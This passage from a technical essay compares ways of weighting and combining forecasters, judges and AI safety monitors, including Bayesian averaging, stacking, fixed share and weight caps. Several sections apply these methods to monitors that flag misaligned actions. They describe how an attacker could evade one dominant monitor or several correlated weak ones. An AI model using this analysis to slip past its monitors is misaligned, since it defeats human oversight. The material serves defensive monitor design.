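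*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) treats independence as the only truly restrictive assumption, because a developer can easily estimate how often each answer is correct. Shared errors usually strengthen the case for following the best judge. If the three 80% judges always vote together, they provide only one judge's evidence, with odds of 4 to 1, so the 95% judge should decide alone.

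The rule applies to votes without probabilities. If the judges give calibrated probabilities, the comparison changes from item to item. A judge that is right 95% of the time overall may give its answer a probability of only 0.7 on a hard item, which is odds of 2.3 to 1. A single judge that gives the opposite answer 0.8 should then overrule it.

### When does the weaker forecaster add nothing?

For numerical forecasts, the standard result comes from Bates and Granger's 1969 paper *The Combination of Forecasts*, which combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. Suppose two forecasters are unbiased, so that their errors average zero. The better one's errors have standard deviation σ₁, the worse one's have σ₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. If the better forecaster has weight w, the variance of the pool's error is

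w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Setting the slope with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The worse forecaster gets the remaining 1 − w, which is

(σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The worse forecaster's optimal weight is zero when the correlation between the two forecasters' errors, ρ, equals σ₁/σ₂. If the errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, the worse forecaster gets no positive weight once the correlation reaches 0.8. In the table, the better forecaster's error variance is 1 in every row.

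| Error correlation | Best weight on the worse forecaster | Error variance with best weights | Error variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| 0.9 | −0.40 | 0.95 | 1.20 |

When the worse forecast is the better one plus unrelated noise, the correlation is exactly σ₁/σ₂, and the worse forecast adds no information to the better one. With these spreads, an equally weighted average does worse than the better forecaster alone once the correlation passes about 0.58, which is below σ₁/σ₂.

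When the correlation is above 0.8, the best weight on the worse forecaster is negative. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) explains that two highly correlated forecasts tend to miss on the same side of the truth, with the worse one usually further off. At a correlation of 0.9, if the better forecaster gives 0.6 and the worse one gives 0.7, the best combination is 1.4 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.56. But estimates of negative weights vary a lot between samples, and setting them to zero often improves the combined forecast. With two forecasters, that gives the better one all the weight.

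When two probability forecasts are combined, the worse forecaster should get some weight if the gap between their Brier scores is smaller than the mean squared difference between their forecasts. Equal weights are better than using the better forecaster alone only if the gap is less than half that difference. In the earlier comparison between Bridgewater's forecasting system and market prices, the gap was 0.015, and the published scores imply a mean squared difference of about 0.045. Bridgewater's system should therefore have had some weight, even though the market price was clearly better.

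### Two cases in which the best model beat the group

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had about 20 language models predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. Fundraising was still under way, so no model could have known the results. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order. The researchers used each project's wins to rank the projects for each model, then measured the rank correlation between that ranking and the money raised.

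Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best single model, with a correlation of 0.74. A combination of the three best models reached about 0.69, and larger groups that included weaker models did worse. Adding the best human investor, who scored 0.45 alone, lowered Gemini's result to 0.67. The only pair that beat Gemini alone was Gemini and GPT-5 Mini, which reached 0.77, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

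The top three are a poor test of what variety can add, because two of them were versions of GPT-5, and rankings from most versions of that model correlated at 0.80 to 0.97 with one another. With only 30 projects, the study also can't reliably distinguish models of similar skill. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 differed by only 0.03, which could easily be due to chance.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap between the best model and the group. The study gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

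The log-odds rule would not have predicted this result if the models' errors had been independent. Claude Opus 4.5 (86.9% accurate) and GPT-5.4 (85.9%) have combined odds of about 40 to 1, compared with 9.5 to 1 for Gemini. A majority of fifteen independent models with the study's measured accuracies would have been correct about 99% of the time. But when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

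Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come from better models or access to legal sources, not from consensus. The evidence is strong against equal voting but weaker against combining models in general, because the vote gave Command R, which was right 57.7% of the time, as much influence as Gemini. A vote among the best few models would be a harder test of their conclusion.

### Was the best model known in advance?

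In both studies, the researchers picked the best model using the same items they used to compare it with the group. But a developer has to choose a model before seeing the answers.

Csaszar and colleagues repeated their test on 26 new projects. GPT-5-high, a version of GPT-5 that reasons for longer, scored about 0.69, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to about 0.63. Across the 19 models in both samples, the two performance rankings correlated at about 0.54. The first test's results were useful for avoiding weak models, but a developer who gave all the weight to its winner would have missed the best model in the second sample.

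The ranking on Colombian law was more stable. The benchmark also has 737 questions that require written answers. Two language models, one of them among the 15 tested, graded the responses against answers by legal experts. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 came first with 0.451 and Gemini 3.1 Pro second with 0.447. The multiple-choice and written rankings had a correlation of 0.94. Choosing Gemini because it came first on the multiple-choice questions would have lowered the score on the written questions by only 0.004, compared with choosing GPT-5.4.

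Picking the wrong leader matters little when the leading models are almost equally good. Selecting a single model does the most damage when the models' track record is short and the leader's advantage depends on the kind of item, as is usual for monitors facing new attacks.

### Performance weights for human experts

Researchers on human judgement have argued for decades about whether to concentrate weight on the experts with the best records. Roger Cooke's "classical model" weights experts who estimate quantities that nobody can yet measure, such as the risk of an engineering failure. The experts first answer calibration questions from their field, and the analyst knows or will learn the true answers to these questions.

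An expert gives a range of plausible values for each question, and the method scores the ranges for statistical accuracy and information. Statistical accuracy is the p-value from a test of whether the true answers fall inside the ranges as often as they should. Information is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the weighted combination of experts the best score.

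P-values can differ enormously between experts, so a few experts often get most of the weight. If seven of ten true answers fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, the chance that an accurate expert would do at least that badly is about 9 in a million. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 and found that the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. In 12 of the studies, the most commonly used version of the method scored the same as the single best expert.

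On the calibration questions used to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of the 33 studies. The dispute is about how well they do on new questions. Clemen (2008) raised this issue in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, and also asked whether the method rewards experts for honest answers. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about 21% of the time.

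In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) objected that removing a question shifts weight towards the experts who did badly on it, and that this bias accumulates over the questions. He split the questions in each of 13 studies in half, set the weights on one half and tested them on the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. If each comparison were a fair coin toss, a result at least that good would occur about 0.5% of the time. Cooke gives 0.12%, the probability of 21 or more successes. The two comparisons within a study share experts, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than either figure suggests.

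Colson and Cooke later trained the weights on 80% of each study's questions and tested them on the rest. In 26 of 33 studies, performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the product of statistical accuracy and information. Their ranges were narrower, which about doubled the information score, but less reliable, with statistical accuracy only about 75% of that for equal weights.

That trade-off can suit an engineer who needs a usable estimate, but it is less attractive when the main danger is a confident wrong answer. Even if unequal weights beat equal weights, that doesn't show that one expert should decide alone. On the original questions, one form of Cooke's weighting typically scored 1.83 times as high as the best expert.

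Cooke also shows that the choice of score can determine which forecaster counts as best. Two imaginary forecasters each give 1,000 daily probabilities of rain, spread evenly from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. With the second, it never rains on days given a probability below 50% and always rains on days given one above 50%. The second has very poor statistical accuracy but a much better Brier score, 0.083 compared with 0.168. Cooke's method would give more weight to the first forecaster, while Hedge on the Brier score would give more weight to the second. A developer could recalibrate the second and get a nearly perfect forecaster.

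### When misses and false alarms have different costs

Research on AI monitors gives some support both to combining monitors and to relying on the best one. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* (Koran et al., 2026) found that varied monitors working together detect misaligned actions better than single monitors or identical copies. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found that combining monitors helps less as the monitors improve, and that choosing them for low correlation did not beat the single best monitor on new data.

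Whether the best monitor should decide alone also depends on how much harm its errors would do. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* links the best voting rule to the decision maker's preferences as well as the judges' abilities. Let k be the odds of an attack before any monitor reports, multiplied by how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm. If the odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000 and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, k is 1. The alarm should sound when k, multiplied by the evidence from all the monitors, exceeds 1.

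Suppose the 95% judge and the two 80% judges from earlier are monitors, each as accurate on attacks as on harmless actions. The best monitor's odds are 19/16, or about 1.19, times the others' combined odds, so it should decide alone only if k is between 0.84 and 1.19. If misses are twice as bad as in the balanced case, the two weaker monitors should overrule it when they both raise an alarm and it doesn't. A 99% monitor in its place should decide alone for any k between about 0.16 and 6.2.

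Real monitors are not equally accurate on attacks and harmless actions, which makes the case for letting the best one dominate much weaker. Suppose monitor A misses 2% of attacks, monitor B misses 30%, and each flags 0.4% of harmless actions. If attacks and harmless actions were equally common, A would be right 98.8% of the time and B 84.8%, and the rule for two judges would let A decide alone.

But B's alarm is strong evidence, because it is 175 times as likely on an attack as on a harmless action (0.70/0.004). A's silence is only about 50 times as likely on a harmless action as on an attack (0.996/0.02). If their errors are independent and k is 1, B's alarm should overrule A's silence. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this because it doesn't separate how informative a monitor's alarms are from how informative its silences are. So when monitors raise few false alarms, one monitor's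 much higher accuracy is a poor reason to ignore the others.

A forecaster faces this problem less directly, because whoever uses its probability can weigh the consequences of errors afterwards. Those consequences still affect which forecaster is best. In the Kickstarter study, the best human investor ranked the projects more accurately overall, with a correlation of 0.45 with the outcome, compared with 0.19 for the combined judgements of 346 managers. But the investor's mistakes were more expensive. The investor's five highest-ranked projects raised only 50% as much as the actual top five, while the managers' five raised 85% as much.

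### When accuracies are uncertain

Berend and Kontorovich show that when a developer has to estimate the judges' accuracies, no voting rule is best for every possible set of accuracies. Putting the observed accuracy directly into the log-odds formula can fail badly. For example, a judge that is right on all of its first five items has an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight, so it overrules all the other judges.

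A Bayesian version avoids this by starting from a prior distribution for each judge's accuracy. If all accuracies from 0 to 1 are equally plausible beforehand, and a judge has been right on k of m items, its weight is

ln((k + 1) / (m − k + 1))

After five correct answers out of five, the judge has corrected odds of 6 to 1. The correction also changes the earlier comparison between one judge with 95% observed accuracy and two with 80%. If the best judge is right on 19 of 20 items and the other two are each right on 16 of 20, the best has odds of 10 to 1 and the other two together have about 11.6 to 1, so they should overrule it. With the same accuracies over 100 items, the odds are 16 to 1 and about 14.9 to 1, so the best judge should decide alone.

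In one of Berend and Kontorovich's simulations, five judges had accuracies drawn at random. Weights based directly on the observed log-odds did better than a cruder rule, which weights each judge by its accuracy minus one half, only with about 60 past items per judge. The Bayesian weights beat both. A monitor's record has to contain enough attacks, and it can take hundreds of them to tell two low miss rates apart.

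The Bates and Granger weight is also sensitive to estimation error, which is one explanation for the forecast combination puzzle. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports that combinations with supposedly optimal weights did poorly on new economic data without a correction. With error spreads of 1 and 1.25 and a true correlation of 0.8, a record of 100 items would typically give an estimated correlation between about 0.73 and 0.87. Across that range, the worse forecaster's estimated weight would vary from 0.12 to −0.23, even if the spreads were known exactly.

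Near this boundary, though, the choice has little effect on accuracy. If the true correlation is 0.73 and a developer drops the worse forecaster, error variance rises by only about 1%. The developer can therefore decide on other grounds, such as the cost of running the second forecaster or the chance that the first will get worse.

### When an attacker responds

Both criteria assume that past accuracy will continue, but an attacker who knows that one monitor decides alone can concentrate on getting past it.

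Even a small chance that an attacker has found a method the best monitor always misses can justify overruling that monitor. In the example with one 95% monitor and two 80% monitors, with k equal to 1, suppose this chance is r. The best monitor's miss rate then rises from 5% to 0.05 + 0.95r. If the method does not affect the other two monitors, their joint alarm should overrule the best monitor's silence once r exceeds about 1%. If the best monitor is a 99% monitor instead, r must exceed about 5%. If the same method defeats all three, the weaker monitors offer no protection against it, and this argument for keeping them no longer applies.

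The risk of attack is another reason to let the best monitor raise an alarm on its own. Under the log-odds vote, three silent monitors that are each 80% accurate outvote an alarm from a 95% accurate monitor by 64 to 19. An attacker who can fool the three weak monitors therefore doesn't need to fool the strong one. The danger is greatest when the weak monitors share a model or training data, because one trick may work on all of them. But the best monitor's silence should not always cancel alarms from the others.

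This problem affects forecasters less, since an election's outcome or a company's earnings rarely depend on which model a developer trusts. A developer can reasonably give one forecaster nearly all the weight if it remains clearly more accurate than the others on new questions and their forecasts add little to its own. For a monitor, the developer would also need evidence that attackers cannot easily find what it misses.

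## Which weighting methods keep several models in use?

When no model is clearly good enough to decide alone, a developer needs a rule that weights models by their past performance without discarding any of them. Stacking does this by choosing weights based on the score of the combined forecast instead of scoring each model separately. Other methods slow down the Bayesian update or limit how unequal the weights can become. Evenly weighted models can still fail on the same items, so a developer has to check for shared failures separately.

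### Stacking

For each item in the record, let pᵢ be the probability that model i gave to what happened. Stacking chooses the non-negative weights, summing to one, that minimise the total over all items of

−ln(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ)

This is the log loss of the linear pool. David Wolpert proposed stacking in 1992, and most early work applied it to single-number predictions. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) extended it to whole probability distributions. Yao and colleagues fit their models to the same data they use to set the weights, so they score each model on observations left out of its fitting. Forecasts made before the outcome was known don't need this step.

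Stacking keeps a second model when adding it lowers the pool's expected log loss. If model A has all the weight, moving a little to model B lowers that loss when the average of p_B/p_A is above 1, where p_A and p_B are the probabilities the models gave to the actual outcome. In Yang and Zhu's example, two models forecast a fair coin and give heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the 0.6 model has all the weight, the ratio is 0.4/0.6 on heads and 0.6/0.4 on tails, which averages about 1.08. Stacking therefore moves weight back towards the 0.4 model, and with enough data it settles near equal weights, which give the correct forecast of 0.5.

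If A is the true model, the average ratio is exactly 1 and B can't improve the pool, so stacking correctly gives A all the weight.

The condition also explains how stacking handles mostly harmless traffic. In the earlier example, monitor A gives every action a 0.001 probability of being an attack, while monitor B gives harmless actions 0.01 and attacks 0.9. Bayesian averaging eventually drops B if fewer than about one action in 750 is an attack. Under stacking, B keeps some weight as long as more than about one action in 100,000 is an attack, because p_B/p_A is 0.991 on a harmless action and 900 on an attack.

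If one action in 1,000 is an attack, the best weight for B is 11%. The pool then gives attacks a score of about 0.10, so an alarm with a threshold of 0.5 would miss every attack even though B keeps its weight.

Stacking also has the same limits as the linear pool. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) repeats Yao and colleagues' concession that stacking can't reproduce the true distribution if it isn't a weighted average of the candidates' distributions. When three calibrated monitors with independent evidence each give an action a probability of 0.3, the correct probability can be above 0.99, but stacking gives 0.3 whatever the weights.

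### Online stacking

Ordinary stacking solves for the weights once, using the whole record. Waxman and colleagues adapt it to records that grow one item at a time and show that choosing the weights is then the same problem as choosing an investment portfolio.

Bayesian averaging is the fund described earlier, which never moves money between models. Online stacking tries to match a fund that restores fixed shares after every item. For the two forecasters with opposite strengths, who give the outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 in alternation, the first fund multiplies its money by 0.27 over every two questions. The fund that keeps returning to equal shares multiplies it by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. (Both funds shrink, because every probability is below 1, but the second shrinks more slowly.)

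Nobody knows the best shares in advance, so an algorithm has to adjust them. One simple choice is exponentiated gradient, which multiplies each weight by

e^(ηpᵢ/p)

and rescales the weights to sum to one. Here p is the probability the pool gave to the outcome and η is the learning rate. The log of the ratio between A's weight and B's changes by η(p_A − p_B)/p on each item. Under Bayesian averaging it changes by ln p_A − ln p_B, whatever the current weights are.

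Dividing by p gives more importance to items on which the pool did badly. If the pool in the coin example gives more weight to the 0.6 model, it does worse on tails than on heads. The 0.4 model then gains more weight on each tail than it loses on each head, so the weights move back towards equal. With the two alternating forecasters and a learning rate of 0.01, one forecaster's weight moves from 50% to about 50.2% and back, so the pool does almost as well as the equal mixture.

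Exponentiated gradient can shift nearly all the weight to one model after a single item. This can happen when a model with almost no weight does well on an outcome to which the others gave almost no probability, because pᵢ/p can then be enormous. The online Newton step takes more computation and also uses the curvature of the loss. If the probabilities stay within known limits, its regret against the best fixed mixture grows only with the logarithm of the record's length.

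### Tests of online stacking

Yao et al. and Waxman et al. both used a test that Leo Breiman devised in the 1990s, in which an outcome depends weakly on each of 15 inputs. In one version, each of 15 regression models uses a single input, so none of them is the true model. In the other, model k uses the first k inputs, so the fifteenth is the true model.

Waxman and colleagues used 1,000 observations to set up the models and then ran the weighting rules on 5,000 more. When none of the models was the true one, online stacking did far better than Bayesian averaging, which put all its weight on one regression. The stacking weights ended close to the fixed weights that would have done best in hindsight. With the true model in the pool, stacking also concentrated its weight on that model and predicted nearly as well as Bayesian averaging.

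The original test by Yao and colleagues used between 5 and 200 observations. Stacking did best when the pool didn't include the true model, even with fairly little data. Bayesian averaging did poorly when the true model was included, because its weights also depend on the prior for each model's internal parameters, and those priors were a poor fit for the pool. Stacking was unstable on the smallest samples.

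A more realistic test used 1,257 daily returns of the S&P 500 share index and a standard type of model that predicts how volatile returns will be. The score is the average log of the probability density given to each day's return, with higher scores being better. Soft-Bayes is a slowed-down form of Bayesian averaging.

| Method | 8 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging | 3.04 | 3.44 |
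| Exponentiated gradient | 3.25 | 3.46 |
| Online Newton step | 3.30 | 3.46 |
| Soft-Bayes | 3.30 | 3.31 |
| Best fixed weights in hindsight | 3.30 | not reported |

With eight models, online stacking gained 0.21 to 0.26 nats a day. With 100 models, the gain fell to 0.02 nats a day, probably because the larger pool contained one model good enough to use alone. That still adds up to about 25 nats over the whole record, but the result comes from only three runs.

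In the test with eight models, exponentiated gradient's score depended heavily on its learning rate. It scored 3.25 with a rate of 0.01, but 2.78 with a rate of 1 and 2.86 with a rate of 0.0001, both worse than Bayesian averaging. A developer who chooses this method therefore needs some past data to set the rate. The online Newton step scored above 3.15 at every setting tried.

### A hybrid with Bayesian averaging

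Bayesian averaging has the better guarantee if a single model is best, but stacking is measured against a better benchmark if a mixture of models is best. Waxman and colleagues combine the two methods by running both and treating each resulting pool as a model. An outer layer of Bayesian averaging starts with equal weights on the two pools and then adjusts how much weight each one gets.

With K models, the hybrid's total log loss exceeds the best single model's by at most ln K + ln 2. For 15 models, that bound is 3.4 nats, compared with 2.7 for Bayesian averaging alone. By the same argument, the hybrid's total log loss exceeds the stacking pool's by at most ln 2, about 0.7 nats.

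The outer weights also collapse onto one pool. For the two alternating forecasters, stacking scores about 0.14 nats per question better than Bayesian averaging, so the outer layer gives stacking 99% of the weight after about 32 questions. This is harmless here because the stacked pool contains both forecasters. But if the Bayesian pool wins, the hybrid relies on whichever model dominates that pool. The guarantee covers only log loss, so it doesn't protect the weight of a monitor that is useful only against attacks that haven't happened yet.

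### Slower Bayesian updating

Lowering the learning rate is the easiest change. With a rate of 0.1 instead of 1, a lead of 10 nats gives the better model 73% of the weight instead of 99.995%. A model that gains 0.02 nats per item needs 2,300 items to reach 99%, ten times as many as before. The bound on regret against the best single model also grows tenfold, from 1.1 to 11 nats for three models. The weight still concentrates on one model eventually, and a model that gives the outcome a probability of zero still loses all its weight at once.

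Forgetting old items can stop the weight from collapsing onto one model. Dynamic model averaging, which Waxman and colleagues also tested, raises every weight to a power γ just below 1 before each Bayesian update. If one model steadily gains d nats per item on another, its lead then levels off at d/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and a gain of 0.02, the lead settles at around 2 nats, and the better of two models has about 88% of the weight.

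Even with forgetting, larger gains still give one model nearly all the weight, and chance can do the same. If two forecasters are equally good and the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats per item, one of them will have over 99% of the weight about 19% of the time. Without forgetting, the probability is 93% after 10,000 items and keeps rising.

Forgetting works best when conditions change. On data from a moving robot arm, Bayesian averaging had an average log score of 0.61, while forgetting scored 0.69 with γ = 0.99 and 0.75 with γ = 0.9. The best fixed weights chosen in hindsight scored 0.66. Exponentiated gradient scored 0.56, even after Waxman and colleagues added a correction to stop its weights from swinging wildly.

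Orseau, Lattimore and Legg (2019), in *Soft-Bayes*, avoid those swings with a different update:

new wᵢ = wᵢ × (1 − η + ηpᵢ/p)

With η = 1 this is Bayesian averaging. With a small η it behaves much like exponentiated gradient, but no single item can move the weights far. On each item, a model keeps at least 1 − η of its weight however badly it predicts, and no model's weight can rise by more than η. If η is 0.05 and a model with half the weight assigns the outcome zero probability, its weight falls to 0.475.

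If the developer sets η for a record of T items and N models, the total log loss exceeds that of the best fixed mixture by at most

2√(TN ln N) + ln N

For two models and 500 items, the bound is about 53 nats. Bayesian averaging lost 72 nats to the equal mixture in the example with alternating forecasters, so the guarantee rules out a loss that large. But the bound grows quickly with the number of models. For 100 models and 1,257 days, it allows a loss of about 1.2 nats a day, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. Waxman and colleagues also attribute the poor Soft-Bayes result with 100 models to a record that was too short for that many models.

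Safe Bayes, developed by Peter Grünwald, uses the data to choose the learning rate. For each of several candidate rates, it goes through the record in order and adds up the expected log loss of one model drawn at random according to the current weights. It then chooses the rate with the lowest total. This protects against the failures that Grünwald and van Ommen found in regression. But the criterion scores models one at a time, so it ignores any advantage a mixture has over its best member. In a fixed pool of forecasters, it can still favour a rate that quickly puts all the weight on the leader.

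### Averaging over resampled records

Bayesian weights can be extreme even when a slightly different record would have favoured another model. To show this, Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, draw M items at random from the N in the record, allowing repeats, and calculate the Bayesian weights from that sample. They repeat this about 100 times and average the weights. The method first appeared in work on evolutionary trees.

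When two wrong models are equally good, ordinary Bayesian averaging on a long record in effect picks one at random. Huggins and Miller prove that if a model's weight is averaged over resamples as large as the record, the average is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the resamples become a smaller fraction of the record as it grows, but not too small, the average approaches one half. For a record of size N, they recommend resamples of size M = N^0.95 by default, or N^0.75 if the models are probably far from the truth and there is plenty of data.

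For a record of 500 items, the default resample size is about 366. In the earlier example, the leader had an average lead of 0.02 nats with a standard deviation of 0.5, and Bayesian averaging gave it odds of 22,000 to 1. The averaged weights give it about 77% of the weight, or about 65% with the smaller resamples, which fits the weak evidence in the record much better.

Resampling also shows how much a monitor's weight depends on one attack. If monitors A and B from the stacking example are weighted on a record of 499 harmless actions and one attack, Bayesian averaging gives B 91% of the weight. But about 48% of the resamples leave out the attack, and in those A gets nearly all the weight. B's average weight over all the resamples is about 53%.

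The calculation takes little compute for language models, because the developer can reuse their recorded answers. If several questions depend on the same event, the developer should resample them as a group, or the method will treat them as separate evidence. When one of the models is true, the averaged weights are slightly less concentrated on a single model than Bayesian weights are.

The averaged weights measure confidence about which model is best. A forecaster that led by an average of 0.1 nats in the same record would get over 99.9% of the weight, even if a mixture predicted better. Yao and colleagues tested a similar method that gives the items random importance instead of redrawing them. It did better than ordinary Bayesian averaging but worse than stacking.

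### Weight floors and fixed share

A model can lose so much weight that it can't recover in time when conditions change. Suppose its weight relative to the leader's has fallen to e⁻⁹⁰, as B's would after 10,000 harmless actions. If it then gains 0.5 nats per item on the leader, it needs 180 items to match the leader's weight. If a floor had kept it at 1% against the leader's 99%, it would need only 10.

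The floor has to apply to the weights that the rule stores and updates. If the developer raises a weight of e⁻⁹⁰ to 1% only when making a forecast, the stored weight doesn't change and the model takes just as long to recover.

With two models, a 1% floor raises log loss by at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per item (about 5 nats over 500 items), because the leader can still hold 99% of the weight. The maximum increase grows with the number of models. With ten models, the other nine hold at least 9% of the weight, and the maximum increase is about 0.09 nats per item. With 100 models, a 1% floor forces all the weights to be equal.

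Fixed share, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1998, creates a floor by redistributing weight after every update. In a common version, each model gives up a fraction α of its weight and the rule divides the total equally:

new wᵢ = (1 − α)wᵢ + α/N

With two models and α = 0.02, no weight can fall below 1%. The maximum penalty per item is the same as for a simple floor, but the weights can be very different. On harmless traffic, monitor A gains only 0.009 nats per action on monitor B, so the redistribution largely cancels the shift in weight toward A. B settles at about 39% of the weight, compared with 1% under a simple floor.

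The two rules also differ after an attack. Under the simple floor, B's weight jumps from 1% to 90% when B catches an attack, then takes about 750 harmless actions to return to the floor. Under fixed share, B's weight rises from 39% to about 99% but loses half of that gain within about 40 harmless actions. Fixed share suits forecasters whose relative skill changes often. When attacks are rare, its weights lose the evidence too quickly unless α is very small.

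Orseau and colleagues build a form of fixed share into Soft-Bayes. Whenever the learning rate falls, their rule moves the weights slightly back towards their starting values. With their standard learning rate, each model's minimum weight after t items is roughly its starting weight divided by 2t, which falls far more slowly than exponentially.

A weight floor lets a neglected model regain influence only after outcomes show that it is doing better. Until then, a monitor with a 1% weight can add at most 0.01 to the linear pool's score, so it has almost no chance of raising an alarm.

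### Caps, shrinkage and penalties

A cap sets a maximum weight for each model and gives any excess to the others. If no weight exceeds c, the sum of the squared weights can't exceed c, so the effective number of models is at least 1/c. A cap of 0.4 guarantees an effective number of at least 2.5, and it also prevents any one monitor from blocking an alarm at a threshold of 0.5 when all the others give a score near 1.

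Capping the leader's weight can hurt the pool's score when the leader is right and the others are badly wrong. With a cap of 0.4, the pool can score up to 0.92 nats (−ln 0.4) worse than the leader on one item. The loss is usually much smaller. If the leader gives the outcome a probability of 0.9 and the others give it 0.8, the pool gives it 0.84 and loses about 0.07 nats.

Shrinkage moves the learned weights part of the way towards equal ones. Moving weights of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 halfway gives about 0.65, 0.18 and 0.17. This raises the effective number from 1.06 to about 2.1, but the leading monitor still has more than half the weight. To bring it below half, the developer would have to move the weights about three quarters of the way. Shrinkage is most useful when the record is short, because the bias it adds matters more as the record grows.

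A developer can instead penalise concentrated weights while learning them. One common penalty is

c × [w₁ ln(Nw₁) + … + wₙ ln(Nwₙ)]

The penalty is zero for equal weights and c ln N when one model has all the weight. If the developer adds it once to the total log loss with c = 1, the penalty for giving one of three models all the weight is only 1.1 nats, which a long record will easily outweigh. For the penalty to have a lasting effect, c must grow with the number of items.

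Vassend adds a penalty of this kind to stacking, but his pulls the weights towards a set of starting weights that favours models with less overfitting. He compared methods for combining six standard machine-learning models on twelve datasets. His method had the lowest average log loss, 0.337, compared with 0.341 for plain stacking and 0.344 for exponential weighting. It beat plain stacking by the most on the smallest dataset, which had 65 observations (0.270 against 0.287). Plain stacking did better on the largest dataset, which had about 30,000 observations (0.321 against 0.326). In a simulation, his weights also varied less from sample to sample than the other two methods' weights.

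When Vassend used equal starting weights instead, predictions became much worse. His method scores each model on the same data it was fitted to, so the starting weights have to correct for overfitting. Forecasters that never saw the outcomes don't need this correction, and his formula gives them equal starting weights anyway. His result therefore isn't evidence against shrinking language models' weights toward equality.

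### Choosing models that add information

A developer who can run only a few models has to choose them before weighting them. If the models' errors were independent, the most accurate models would be the right choice. For models with correlated errors, Turkmen and colleagues propose a greedy method. It starts with the most informative model, then repeatedly adds the one whose answers add the most information about the correct answer, given the answers of the models already chosen.

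In a test on 8,366 yes-or-no medical questions, choosing by accuracy picked four OpenAI models in a row. The greedy method picked two of them, GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, and then Qwen3-235b, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although these were less accurate. Latent correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. With five models, the greedy method had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for choosing by accuracy.

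Choosing models only for variety did not work as well. A method that penalised models for repeating one another's answers added GPT-4.1-nano as its third model, even though that model was only 66.8% accurate. The method's error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. On film reviews, where the average latent correlation was 0.90, no choice of models helped much.

The greedy method needs many labelled examples. Turkmen and colleagues combined the chosen models by estimating the most likely answer for each pattern of responses. Five models have 32 possible patterns, but twelve have 4,096, and only about 6,700 questions were available for the estimates. Using all twelve models gave a higher error rate than using a good selection. Few developers have enough labelled attacks to do this for monitors, though planted attacks could help. The correct answer was also "yes" for half of the questions in this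 test, whereas in a record with almost no attacks, the method would mostly pick monitors that help to identify harmless actions.

### Near-copies of one model

A developer who weights every model equally can concentrate influence without noticing, because versions of the same model count as separate sources. Suppose a pool contains three versions of one model, which always give the same score, and two unrelated monitors. Each has a weight of 20%, so the three versions together have 60%. If they score an attack at 0.05 and the other two monitors score it at 0.99, the pool's score is 0.43, which is too low to trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.5. Yet the effective number of models is 5, the highest possible for this pool.

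Weighting by family gives each family a third of the weight and divides that share among its members. The three versions then have a ninth each, the pool's score rises to 0.68, and the alarm sounds. A cap should also apply to whole families, since three copies with 0.3 each would satisfy a per-model cap of 0.4 while holding 0.9 of the weight together.

Duplicate models also distort Bayesian averaging. If every entry starts with the same weight, k identical models together start with k times the weight of a single rival, an advantage of ln k nats. Yao and colleagues show the effect with data from a bell curve centred on 3.4 and eight candidate curves centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. The curve at 3 is the closest, and its expected lead over the curve at 4 grows by 0.1 nats per observation. After 15 observations the expected lead is 1.5 nats, so five copies of the curve at 4, which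 start with an advantage of about 1.6 nats, would typically outweigh it. As Yao and colleagues added copies, the predictions of Bayesian averaging got worse.

Stacking's predictions stayed the same because a copy of a model adds no new mixture to choose from. However, the division of weight among the copies is arbitrary, since any division gives the same forecast. The effective number of models calculated from those weights can therefore be high even if only one distinct model is contributing. One remedy for Bayesian averaging is a dilution prior, which gives less starting weight to models that resemble one another, much as family weighting does.

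The hard part is deciding which models belong to the same family. Company names are a poor guide, because the Google and Writer models shared nearly all their wrong answers. A developer can group models by how often they fail on the same items, but this again requires labelled failures. Limiting a family's total weight makes the pool less accurate if that family is much better than the rest or its versions make usefully different mistakes.

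### Comparing the methods

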